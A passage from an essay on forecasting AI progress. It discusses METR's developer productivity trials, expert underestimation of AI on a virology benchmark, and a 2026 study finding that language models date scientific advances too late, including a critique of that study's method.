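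METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more, and the new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, which were probably the tasks where AI helped most. Lower pay, of $50 an hour, may have made this worse. Task times had also become harder to record, because a developer could leave several agents running and do something else. METR concluded that it needed a new study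 design.

The forecast of a 24% time saving was badly wrong in early 2025 but may have been about right a year later. Anyone who responded to the first result by expecting AI to slow programmers down would have been wrong by the time the second came out.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much AI benefits them on simple tasks too, and that they use it more than they expect to. Participants could choose whether to use AI on each of four tasks. On the easy versions, 38% did, compared with a predicted rate of 20%.

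Experts made the opposite error when forecasting how AI would do on a test of biological knowledge, and underestimated it. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists at answering questions about laboratory problems. Most expected this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it in April 2025, within months of the forecasts. This suggests that the participants underestimated how well AI would answer the questions. Epoch AI goes further and describes them as "drastically underestimating uplift", meaning how much AI helps people do such work. METR's trial is a good reason not to assume that a high score means a large amount of help.

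### AI models as forecasters

Language models have no disappointing work experience to draw on, but they have learned from a huge record of the past. If they also predict advances later than they actually happen, then working with old machines isn't necessary for that error.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. In one task, they described an advance and asked for the month and year it would become public. All six models gave dates that were too late. The median error was four months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3, six and a half for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 26 for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 predicted that one finding about opioid drugs in mice would come out in November 2029, but it came out in December 2025.

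Training on text from the past could produce this. If science has sped up, most of a model's training text describes a time when similar steps took longer. Many of the texts will also contain earlier experts' cautious forecasts. The differences between models are harder to explain this way. The training data for LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-4o end within two months of each other, in late 2023, but the models' median errors are 22 months apart. They were probably trained on different texts, but it is hard to see how that alone could explain so large a gap.

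Wu and colleagues took their events from published papers, so every advance with a date to predict had already happened. Choosing events this way could make even an unbiased forecaster's predictions look too late. Suppose a thousand possible advances are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. A sensible forecaster who can't tell them apart will guess five years for each. If someone scores only the advances that have arrived after two years, which took one year on average, the guesses will seem four years too late.

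The wording of the questions may also matter. Asking when somebody "will" develop a method implies that nobody has, so a model whose training ended in August 2025 may be less likely to answer with a date in 2024. This would explain why GPT-5.4 dated advances from before the end of its training slightly less accurately than later ones, even though its training data could have covered the earlier ones. Errors on advances that were already published don't measure how well a model predicts progress.

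The models also tended to give the same few dates repeatedly. The researchers point out that always guessing the events' average date would have scored 0.86, against GPT-5.4's 0.27, where 1 is perfect. But only someone who already knew when the events happened could do that. The events after GPT-5.4's training all fell within about seven months, so their average date was close to every one of them.

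A lack of information seems to explain only part of the error. When GPT-5.4 could search for material from before its training ended, its score for dates rose by 0.07. With an unrestricted search, it rose by another 0.44. Wu and colleagues treat this second gain as a measure of weak forecasting, but an unrestricted search can find the paper and its date.

Given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, people scored 0.65 for dates and GPT-4o scored 0.54. The people answered after many of the advances had happened. They skipped any they recognised, but unlike GPT-4o, they still knew roughly how fast AI had progressed since.

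One question avoids some of these problems because the researchers asked it in advance. In April 2026, the best score on a version of OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use, was 79.6%, and the models were asked to predict when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This is a fairer test of whether the models' predictions are too late, but it is only one question.

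### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here varied forecasters' experience with older computing. Wagenaar and Sagaria came closest. They compared people who dealt with growth in their daily lives with people who didn't, but they didn't assign that experience at random, and it was unrelated to computers.

Researchers can't assign people to spend the 1980s building expert systems, but they could test a brief version of that experience. Half of a group would spend a day writing rules for a program that keeps breaking, while the other half would spend it training a program on examples. Everyone would then forecast results on the same benchmarks for the following year. A day provides far less experience than a career, but if the two groups' forecasts differed, that would be the first direct evidence that this kind of experience changes forecasts. The benchmark results would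 show whether it had made them better or worse.
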